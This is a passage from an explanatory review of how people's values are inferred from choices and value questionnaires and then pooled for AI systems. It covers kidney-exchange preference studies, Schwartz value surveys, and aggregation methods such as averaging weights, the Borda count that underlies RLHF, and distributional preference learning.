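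2. They guess the agent's weights and use them to combine the value scores into a single reward.
3. They work out how an agent seeking that reward would behave.
4. They compare how often this agent and the observed one take each action in each situation, adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and go back to step 3.

The first step uses comparisons because good behaviour alone gives too little information. If an agent always picks *a* over *b* and *c*, we learn that *a* is best but not whether *b* is better than *c*.

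The method assumes that everyone agrees on how much each action serves each value, that agents combine values in a weighted sum, and that they act mainly on those values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it on simulated agents that met these assumptions.

In one simulation, firefighters in a burning building weigh professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible whatever the danger. For example, evacuating people from a severe fire without knowing the state of the building serves proximity but may be unprofessional. The method recovered the weights of all six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

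It was less successful with drivers on a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, who weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The table shows three of the ten drivers, and its last column shows how often the learned weights gave the right preference between two randomly selected routes.

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|
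| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The learned weights led to the same routes as the true ones for every driver, but they gave the driver in the last row a weight of 0.15 on sustainability, which she didn't care about at all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster routes also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time makes much the same choices as one who wants to save fuel. This is the same problem as in the solar-panel example. If electric cars or a new road broke the link between speed and fuel use, an agent with the learned weights might choose slower routes that the driver doesn't want.

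How the agents chose may also explain why the firefighters' priorities were easier to infer. The firefighters chose partly at random but took better actions more often, so the frequency of each choice showed how close two options were. The drivers always took the best route, so their choices showed only which option was best.

Both tests were easier than working with real people would be. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues calculated the frequencies in step 4 directly from the rules that the agents followed, but for a real person they would have to estimate them from a limited number of observed actions. They acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the method on real sequences of decisions.

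### Preferences and mistakes

People also make mistakes, so the same choice can be consistent with different values. A driver who always takes the highway may care about fuel and be good at choosing routes. She may care only about time and wrongly believe that the highway is faster. Or she may take it out of habit and not care about either.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to work out what a person wants. What she does depends on her wants and on how she turns them into actions, and different combinations of the two produce exactly the same behaviour.

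In an extreme case, one person always succeeds in getting what she wants, while a second person wants the exact opposite and always picks the option that is worst by her own standards. They do the same thing in every situation, so no experiment could tell them apart. The driver on the Shanghai map was a milder case, since observing her where speed and fuel use conflict would have revealed her weights. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that their problem remains however many environments we observe.

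Armstrong and Mindermann show that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't separate the true explanation of a person's choices from others that would lead to very bad decisions on her behalf. One reason is that people's mistakes are complicated, so an account of what someone wants, together with all her biases and lapses, is longer than "she wanted everything she did." An agent that accepted the shorter account would treat her mistakes as her values and might help her repeat them.

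They argue that we need simple normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake and what counts as a preference. We make these all the time. For example, when someone shouts at a friend and later apologises, we usually assume that the apology reflects her values better than the shouting does. But both are behaviour, and we can't learn which to trust from observation alone.

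The methods in this section also rely on such assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that agents choose rationally according to their values. Liscio and colleagues cite the argument as a reason to look at people's motivations, but they must assume that motivations are a better guide to values than choices when the two conflict. Both assumptions may be reasonable for a particular use, but a good match with behaviour doesn't prove either.

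### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) shows how ordinary people's choices can be turned into weights that an algorithm can use. In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets can tie. The study used people's moral judgements to decide between them.

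They first asked 100 people to name four things a kidney policy should take into account and four it shouldn't. The most popular suggestions were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Age got 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, but the researchers had given it as an example in the question.

They then described eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs and chose who should get the kidney in each. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy was chosen in 94.0% of comparisons. A patient of the same age and drinking habits who had skin cancer in remission was chosen in 76.8%. The otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank was chosen in 56.1%, more often than the 30-year-old who had drunk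 heavily and had skin cancer in remission, at 43.5%.

Freedman and colleagues estimated weights for the eight patients from these choices and tested them in simulated exchanges. Using the weights considerably changed some patients' chances of getting a kidney, particularly those in patient–donor pairs with blood types that are hard to match. But the exact sizes of the weights mattered little as long as they ranked the patients in the same order. When two sets of swaps differ only in which of two patients gets a kidney, any weights that rank those patients the same way pick the same set. The sizes would matter more if the algorithm could give up a transplant to save a higher-priority patient, which Freedman and colleagues didn't allow.

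These weights are on patients' characteristics, not on values, so the same choice can reflect different values. A person who favours the 30-year-old may want to save as many years of life as possible, or may think that everyone deserves a chance to grow old. Participants were also asked about each pair only once, so the study does not show whether they would have made the same choices a week later.

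### Whether people repeat their choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people about the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, which used more complicated cases. Many didn't finish, so the analysis covers only the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions. These people were probably more conscientious than average.

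Each session had 60 pairs of patients. The researchers repeated six of the pairs in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. They swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of the details to make the repeats harder to recognise. They designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

In one controversial pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant and could then work 20 hours a week. A supports an elderly relative, has waited five years and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work 40 hours a week. B supports no one, has waited three years and is obese. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

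Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a participant's answers to the same pair that matched her most frequent answer. A participant who chose A in eight out of ten sessions would have a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible stability is 50%.

Average stability was at least 99% for the easy pairs. The paper's abstract says that people changed 10–18% of their answers to controversial pairs, while its discussion gives 10–15%. Two of the pairs in the first study turned out to be less controversial than planned. For the four pairs that did divide people, the average share of changed answers ranged from 10.3% to 14.2%. Individuals ranged from perfect stability to an even split, and only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

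These figures make people look more consistent than an ordinary retest would, because they compare each answer with the person's most frequent one. For the pair described above, average stability was 86.4%. Given how much stability varied between people, two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five, and two answers from different people about half the time. Most of the disagreement about this pair therefore comes from differences between people, but a good part of it would remain even if everyone leaned the same way.

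Boerstler and colleagues also report similar results from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found in 2023 that 8–20% of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

### Why the answers change

Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. In the second study, people took longer over the controversial answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual one. The number of details on which the patients differed didn't explain much either. In one easy pair, the patients differed on all five, but people answered consistently 99% of the time.

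The best explanation for the inconsistent answers was that some decisions were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how much weight each participant gave each detail, and calculated a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when their scores for the two patients were further apart (a Spearman correlation of 0.54). The test is slightly circular, because the weights came partly from the same repeated answers, and someone who keeps switching between two patients pulls the two estimated scores together. But the repeated pairs were a minority of the answers, so this probably doesn't account for the whole effect.

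Close calls are also the choices that narrow the weights the most, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. The two trips taken by the driver with a weight of 0.667 on efficiency put her weight between 0.571 and 0.727. If she had been in a different mood on the second trip and taken the slower route, we would have concluded that her weight was below 0.571, which excludes her true weight.

Some people may change their answers even though their views are stable. A person who thinks that two patients have equally strong claims still has to pick one, and may pick differently each time, because the survey gives her no way to say that the claims are equal. An "equal" option would help, although Boerstler and colleagues warn that the patients will still care how the tie is broken.

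### What changes in a fitted model

Boerstler and colleagues tested how much these changes affect a model of someone's preferences. They trained a separate random forest on each participant's answers from each session, used the models to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients (nearly six million pairs in the second study), and measured how often two models' predictions matched.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
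|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| A fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The last row comes from simulated participants who always followed the same simple rule, such as favouring the patient who had waited longer and looking at other details only to break ties. Since the rule never changed, their models differ on more than a tenth of the pairs only because 60 answers aren't enough to learn it exactly. So changes in the person can explain less than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions. The share may be even smaller, since real people's rules could be harder to learn from 60 answers than the simple one.

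Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of the same person agreed with each other only about six percentage points more than models of different people did. The comparison was uneven, because they trained each same-person model on one session but each different-person model on all of a person's sessions. Having far less data would lower the same-person models' agreement, so the gap would probably have been wider if the researchers had also used single sessions to compare different people.

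### What this means for labels collected once

If each person answers each question only once, a personal model can represent a passing answer or a careless mistake as a lasting view. For easy cases, one answer is nearly always enough. Boerstler and colleagues think 80–90% stability is acceptable for many purposes, but not for deciding who gets a kidney.

The results of the kidney studies may not carry over directly to value labels. Deciding who should get a kidney means weighing several considerations against each other, whereas an annotator may only have to say whether an act serves security. The annotator's judgment could be more stable, or less stable if the description is vague. The studies don't test this. Both samples were small and mostly American, and none of the participants had a stake in the decisions.

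Asking again on another day helps more for some people than for others. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, asking once has a 14% chance of getting the other answer, while taking the majority of three answers lowers that chance to about 5%. For someone who is split evenly, the majority of three answers is as arbitrary as a single one. Her repeated answers are still useful because they show that her weights put the two options close together, which a model can record as a tie.

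## What value questionnaires show about differences between people

The kidney studies needed hundreds of choices from each participant, and many changed some of their answers between sessions. A questionnaire asks people directly what matters to them, and a short one takes about five minutes. Psychologists have used Schwartz's questionnaires in dozens of countries, so the results can show how far people in different places share the same priorities.

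### How the questionnaires work

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the four questionnaires Schwartz developed. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists abstract values, such as "equality" for universalism and "wealth" for power, with a short explanation of each. Respondents first choose their most and least important values. They then rate the others against those two, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The scale has more points on the positive side because people consider most values at least somewhat important.

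In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, choosing one of six answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The description "It is important to her to have a good time", for example, measures hedonism. Respondents only need to recognise their values in someone else, so they don't need to have thought about them in the abstract.

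| | SVS | PVQ, 21 items | PVQ, 40 items | Revised PVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 57 | 21 | 40 | 57 |
| Minutes to complete | 10–20 | 2–5 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Average reliability of the ten values | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Language versions | 43 | 35 | 36 | 45 |

Reliability means how consistently people answer the different questions about one value, where 1 is perfect. At a reliability of 0.57, the typical error in one person's score is about two thirds of the standard deviation between people. This may overstate the error, since the questions about a value deliberately cover different sides of it. Such errors mostly cancel out in the average of a thousand people, but not in the profile of a single user. They also affect Value Portrait, which used a 21-item questionnaire.

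### Why researchers centre the scores

Suppose that three people rate three values on the PVQ's six-point scale.

| Person | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Mean | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Emil | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Farah | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Farah's raw rating for benevolence is higher than Emil's, but benevolence is Emil's top value, while Farah rates it no higher than the other values. Emil may avoid the top of the scale. Centring, which subtracts each person's mean from that person's ratings, shows that Dana and Emil have the same priorities. Schwartz considers relative priorities more useful for most purposes, because people's actions depend on trade-offs between the values that favour an action and the values that oppose it.

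Because centred scores always add up to zero, rating one value higher lowers the centred scores for the others. If Farah becomes a parent and raises security to 6, her centred score for benevolence falls from 0 to −0.33, although she cares about benevolence as much as before. Centring also hides the difference between someone who cares deeply about everything and someone who cares about very little. The manual for the revised PVQ, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), therefore recommends centred scores for some analyses and not for others.

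### An order of values that most countries share

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared SVS results from 63 countries. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and checked the results on about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54. They centred the scores by sample instead of by person, which does not change the order of a country's averages.

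| Value | 13 countries | Teachers | Students | American students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 | 4.52 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 | 3.53 |
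| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 | 2.67 |

Benevolence comes first and power last in every column. To see how well this order fits each country, Schwartz and Bardi correlated the country's ten averages with the averages of all the other countries. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 countries, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that children aged 7 to 11 already show the typical adult order, based on 3,088 children in six countries.

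These correlations compare scores rather than ranks, and they depend heavily on the lowest-scoring values. The top five values in the first column are within 0.53 points of each other, while power is almost two points below them. If a country gave the top five the same scores in reverse order, with conformity first and benevolence fifth, its scores would still correlate at 0.95 with the original ones. The rank correlation is more sensitive to such changes and would fall to 0.78. The actual median rank correlations were higher, at 0.91 for the 13 countries and 0.82 for students, so the countries agree on more than the unimportance of power.

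Two groups' averages can correlate highly even when the groups rank some values very differently. The American students' averages correlate at 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, but the Americans put achievement second and universalism seventh. Schwartz and Bardi argue that a group's values are easier to interpret in comparison with the worldwide averages than on their own. For example, we learn little about the Americans from their high ranking of benevolence, because almost every group puts it near the top, but their low score for universalism is unusual.

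The main exceptions to the shared order were the Black African samples, which put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Uganda had the lowest correlation with the shared order, at 0.57. Answers were unreliable in some of these samples, but noise can't explain the whole pattern, because the African samples closely matched one another (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students). Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that growing up in a large, crowded household, often with more than ten people, makes obedience to shared rules more necessary. They also tentatively attribute the worldwide order to what groups need from their members, which is first cooperation and then work and problem solving.

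Their "representative" samples are also narrower than the word suggests. The Chinese sample is 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African sample is 249 employed white people in a single town.

### How similar averages can hide different people

A country's averages may not describe anyone who lives there. Suppose that every person in two countries belongs to one of three types, with these centred scores:

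| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Free spirit | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| Striver | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Average of country X (5 carers, 3 free spirits, 2 strivers) | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Average of country Y (4 carers, 5 free spirits, 1 striver) | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

The four values rank in the same order in both averages, which correlate at 0.97. But nobody in either country has that order, and the strivers' priorities are the exact reverse of the carers'. An agent that assigned the national profile to everyone in country X would rank benevolence first for the strivers, who rank it last.

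Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, criticise the usual practice of describing a culture by its average member. They propose counting how many people in a country hold each set of priorities, which would reveal the three types in the example.

In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) analyzed data from 33 countries using latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. They found six classes across Europe, which differed in how they ranked the values and how strongly they preferred some to others.

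### How much of the variation lies between countries

To measure the role of country, researchers split the variation in a value's scores into differences between national averages and differences between people in the same country. In the invented example, the national averages for benevolence differ by 0.2 points, while individual scores range from −2 to +2. Differences between the countries account for less than 1% of the variation in benevolence and about 2% of the variation in security.

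Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined this question with three large collections of data:

- SVS answers from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- PVQ answers from 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- answers to the World Values Survey, which asks about values differently, from 84,887 people in 62 countries

They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and conclude that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines people's values. People everywhere largely agreed that values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important. If a value reflects a shared national culture, people within a country should agree about it while countries differ. Only conformity was a good candidate. It's also the value on which the African samples departed most visibly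 from the usual order.

National differences could look smaller than they are if people judge themselves against their neighbours. A polite person in a very polite country might think she is ordinary and give conformity a middling score. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this effect and for national differences in how people use the rating scale, and ruled out both as explanations of their results.

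A small share of variation between countries doesn't prove that individuals differ a lot, because a share doesn't measure the total amount of variation. If nearly everyone gave benevolence the same score, the few remaining differences could still be mostly between people in the same country. Random error also lowers the share between countries, because it adds to the differences between individuals but averages out of national means. Suppose 10% of the raw variation lies between countries and 40% of the rest is error. Without the error, the share between countries would be about 16%, and a user's country would still be a poor guide to her priorities.

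### Whether translated questions measure the same thing

These comparisons assume that people with the same priorities give the same answers in every language. One PVQ item reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." If the nearest word for "annoy" in another language suggests a serious offence, speakers of that language will agree with the item more readily, and their country will look more conformist than it is.

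Schwartz tries to prevent such differences by having a second bilingual person, who hasn't seen the original, translate each version back into English. Schwartz then comments on the problems, and the process usually takes at least three rounds. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the revised PVQ, tested in 32 languages, measured 15 of the 19 narrower values reliably in the vast majority of groups. But reliability isn't enough for comparing averages, because if everyone who speaks a language reads "annoy" in the same stronger sense, their answers can be consistent and still too high.

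The SVS distinguished all ten values in only 30% of the samples Schwartz examined, compared with 80% for the revised PVQ. The values tended to be easier to distinguish in larger samples and in samples from richer countries, so the failures may partly depend on who answered and how many people did.

Translation errors are unlikely to have produced the broad order that Schwartz and Bardi found. Their data came from 39 language versions, and the order was similar across countries despite the different wording. They also split the questions about each value into two random halves, repeated this 20 times, and found that the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.82 after a correction for length. A few badly translated words could explain the gap of 0.04 points between universalism and security, but the gap between benevolence and power is far too large for that.

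### How much priorities change over the years

An agent that stores someone's answers also needs to know how long they remain valid. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* analysed 34,129 sets of answers that 10,860 people gave over 11 years. It measured seven of Schwartz's values with centred scores and split the variation into lasting differences between people and change within each person.

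Between 45% (for hedonism) and 59% (for conformity) of the variation was between people. The study attributes the rest to changes in people's values, but part of it must be error. If nobody's values changed and the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.6, similar to the SVS, about 40% of the variation would still be within people. The within-person share in the Dutch data was 41% to 55%, so real change may account for much less of the variation, especially for conformity. Personal characteristics and individual trends over time explained only a small proportion of the variation, which is consistent with scores that fluctuate more than they drift in one direction.

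Error is a particular problem when a panel asks only a few questions about each value. With a single question, a careless answer looks the same as a change in values. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) built measures of eight Schwartz values from an older questionnaire in the Dutch LISS panel. They had only one or two questions each for self-direction, stimulation, hedonism and security.

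### From a score to a decision

Questionnaire scores relate to behaviour. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies that link them to voting, shopping, religious observance and doctors' choice of specialty. These links are tendencies across many people and don't determine what one person will do when two of her values conflict.

Suppose a friend asks Dana to help him move house on the evening before her job interview. Compared with staying at home to prepare, helping him scores +0.5 on benevolence and −1 on achievement. Dana rated benevolence 6 and achievement 4, but an agent must turn these ratings into weights to use them in a weighted sum. If it divides each rating by their total, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and helping scores −0.10. If it exponentiates her centred scores of +1 and −1 and then divides each result by their total, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and helping scores +0.32. Both methods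 give benevolence more weight, but staying at home scores higher under the first and helping scores higher under the second, and nothing in Dana's answers shows which is right.

The questions also deliberately leave out context. Schwartz acknowledges that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones, and says that researchers can change the instructions to ask about work or family. That would help with decisions that clearly belong to one area of life, but Dana's decision involves both her career and her friend, so it isn't obvious which set of answers an agent should use.

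A high score for benevolence does not settle a conflict within that value, such as whether to be honest or kind about a friend's novel.

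## What happens when many people's judgements are pooled into one profile

Questionnaires and observed choices can give each person a separate profile, but many systems have to serve a lot of people. A town adopts one energy policy, and a company usually trains one chatbot for all its users. Developers therefore pool people's judgements, either by averaging the weights in their profiles or by training one model on everyone's choices. The two methods can favour different options for the same group of people.

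### Averaging the weights

Suppose that everyone agrees on how far each action serves each value, and people differ only in their weights. The average of the scores that they would give an action *a* is then

average score(*a*) = *w̄*₁ × *g*₁(*a*) + *w̄*₂ × *g*₂(*a*) + … + *w̄*ₘ × *g*ₘ(*a*)

where *w̄*₁ is the average weight on value 1. The groundings are the same for everyone, so it makes no difference whether we average the scores or the weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this result to justify averaging stakeholders' weights, since the policy that scores best on the average weights also gives stakeholders the highest average score.

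The pooled profile depends on shared groundings, meaning a common understanding of what counts as each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think a consensus grounding can represent everyone's intuitions acceptably well, while priorities remain specific to each person. But averaging the weights people give to each value loses any disagreement about what counts as, for example, kindness.

People's scores must also be on comparable scales. Suppose one person cares only about honesty, and another cares equally about honesty and kindness. If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 for honesty and 0.25 for kindness, a ratio of three to one. The heart transplant paper instead scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives averages of about 0.85 and 0.35, or 2.4 to one. An action that gains 0.3 on honesty and loses 0.8 on kindness would be worthwhile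 under the first scaling but not under the second, although both people's priorities are the same in each case. Without rescaling, even a few people with strong opinions can dominate the total, a problem that *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls fanaticism.

### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose six people in a group of ten weigh honesty at 0.7 and kindness at 0.3, and the other four do the reverse. The average profile weighs honesty at 0.54 and kindness at 0.46. If the group uses this profile to choose between telling a friend that her novel is dull and praising it, they will tell her it is dull. They will choose honesty whenever equal amounts of honesty and kindness are at stake, so in these cases they will never do what the four people prefer.

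The average profile favours the kinder action when that action gains at least 1.17 times as much kindness as it loses in honesty, whereas the majority would require a ratio of at least 2.33. When the ratio is at least 1.17 but below 2.33, the profile therefore matches the minority's choice.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, calculated how often a minority wins its disputes with the majority under averaging. They treat each group's weights as an arrow and assume that every possible trade-off between the options is equally common. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more the groups disagree. Their model gives these shares:

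| Minority's share of the population | Disputes won at 60° | At 90° | At 150° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does much worse when the groups are strongly opposed. But an angle above 90° requires negative weights, meaning one group wants less of something that the other wants more of. Priority profiles have only positive weights, so a minority loses fairly little from averaging in this model. The four people in the example would win just under 40% of their disputes. Which choices come up matters more, because if most of them resemble the one about the novel, the four will lose nearly all of them.

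People who know that their weights will be averaged also have a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always report weights that bring the average exactly to its true priorities. If the majority and the minority settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

This proof allows negative weights, but exaggeration helps the majority even without them. If all ten people in the example exaggerate as much as they can, the average weight on honesty rises from 0.54 to 0.6. With seven people in the majority instead of six, it would reach 0.7, which is what the majority wants. Paid annotators have little to gain from exaggerating, but residents consulted about a wind farm might have a lot.

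Feffer and colleagues discuss two ways to remove the incentive to misreport. One is to take the median of each weight instead of the average, but the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. The other is to pick a person at random and use that person's profile for everyone. This gives each group a chance of winning equal to its share of the population, but the result depends on luck and ignores everyone who wasn't picked.

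### Training one model on everyone's choices

Averaging requires a profile for each person. Developers can avoid building individual profiles by pooling everyone's choices and fitting a single Bradley–Terry score to each option. This is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a chatbot's replies and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer.

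Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ in ways the dataset doesn't record, the scores rank the options by Borda count. This voting rule adds up each option's share of wins against every other option and puts the highest total first.

Suppose that people compare three ways of responding to the friend's novel:

- *a*: tell her that it's dull
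- *b*: praise the best chapter and say that the rest needs work
- *c*: praise the whole book

In this group, 51% of people rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and 49% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*.

| Option | Wins against *a* | Wins against *b* | Wins against *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| *b* | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| *c* | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 |

The model ranks *b* first, although a narrow majority prefers *a* to *b*. Everyone prefers *b* to *c*, but only a narrow majority prefers *a* to *c*, and this difference outweighs *a*'s lead over *b*.

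The theorem holds because fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. An option with a higher score always has more predicted wins in total, so the scores must be in the same order as the totals. In this example, the best-fitting scores predict that *b* beats *a* 67% of the time, *a* beats *c* 69% of the time and *b* beats *c* 82% of the time. The totals are right, but all three predictions are wrong, and the model wrongly predicts that the majority prefers *b* to *a*.

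If the dataset didn't include *c*, *a* would win by 0.51 to 0.49. The learned order of *a* and *b* therefore depends on whether the dataset includes a third option that is nobody's first choice. A model trained with *c* will still rank *b* above *a* when *c* isn't available.

The result also depends on which pairs people compare. The theorem assumes that they compare every pair equally often. If nobody had compared *b* with *c*, *a* would come first. Whoever assembles the dataset can therefore change the result by choosing different pairs, even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

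Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 51% claimed to prefer *c* to *b*, the totals would be 1.02 for *a*, 1.00 for *c* and 0.98 for *b*, and *a*, their first choice, would win. But if the 49% responded by also claiming to prefer *c* to *b*, the winner would be *c*, the option the majority likes least.

An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers who train models on preferences often end up using a voting rule such as Borda count, even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

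The theorem doesn't apply exactly to every value model. It assumes that data is unlimited and that each option can have any score, whereas a model that calculates scores from a few value weights has less freedom to fit the totals.

### What comparisons leave out

Pooling choices is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people's scores vary around the average in the same random way for every option, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average score. This condition could hold when the variation comes from careless mistakes, but it fails when two groups have opposed priorities.

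They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. A model trained on all the users' choices learns to mention the grant less often. This makes the chatbot slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

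A better algorithm can't always fix this, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose half the users would gain 3 points from seeing some piece of information and the other half would lose 1, for an average gain of 1 point. If the first half gained only 1 point and the second half lost 3, the average would be a loss of 1 point. In both cases, users split evenly on whether to see the information, so their choices can't show whether it does more good than harm.

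Recording who made each choice would show that there are two groups, but not which group has more at stake. Averaging gives an answer only because it assumes that everyone's weights are on the same scale.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. One version uses a bell curve, and another estimates the probability of each of ten score levels. Training adjusts the distributions so that a score drawn at random from one option's distribution is higher than one drawn from another's about as often as people prefer the first option.

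For the friend's novel, the version with separate levels can reproduce the choices exactly. It can fix the scores of *b* and *c* and let *a* score above *b* with 51% probability and below *c* with 49% probability. Anyone looking at the model could then see that the disagreement is about *a*.

The researchers tested the method on pairs of chatbot replies. Some labels showed which reply was more helpful and others showed which was less harmful, but the model wasn't given the criterion used for each pair. They then gave the models 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful, each with a safe reply and a harmful one.

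| Model trained on both kinds of label | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, without caution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, ranked by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The models became safer because each reply was ranked by the low end of its range, the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below, and not because they learned a range by itself. With this ranking, a harmful reply that is helpful by one criterion and terrible by the other ranks low.

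The disagreement in this test was partly artificial. In the original data, a model could guess from the prompt which criterion the annotators had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. The test therefore shows that the method can detect a conflict between two criteria, but not how well it handles groups of people with different priorities.

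Ranking by the low end can also let a small group block an option that everyone else wants, and a chatbot trained this way might avoid any subject on which people disagree. The ranges don't record who holds which view. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true range of people's scores.

### Letting each person's model vote

Another approach is to train a model for each person and have the models vote on each decision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, developed this idea with data from the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people to estimate how much weight each person gives to 23 features, such as the number of people at risk and whether they are crossing legally.

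Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of 1.3 million individual models into one model in advance, because a car about to crash has no time to run them all. The averaged model picked the same option as a Borda vote among the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

Averaging is therefore a good shortcut to a Borda vote on this data. This doesn't mean either method treats minorities well or the individual models are accurate. Each person had answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In a simulation with ten features, models trained on 30 answers per person led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% for models trained on 100.

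Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that nearly all common voting rules accept the same winner once the weights have been averaged. The rules agree only because averaging has replaced the voters with a single set of weights. If the voters in the novel example keep their own models, a majority vote picks *a* and a Borda vote picks *b*, so somebody has to choose which rule to use.

Separate models are more practical for small groups. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped decide who should get donated food. Many of them compared up to 100 pairs of options, and their individual models predicted about 90% of their choices.

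### Protecting the people who are served worst

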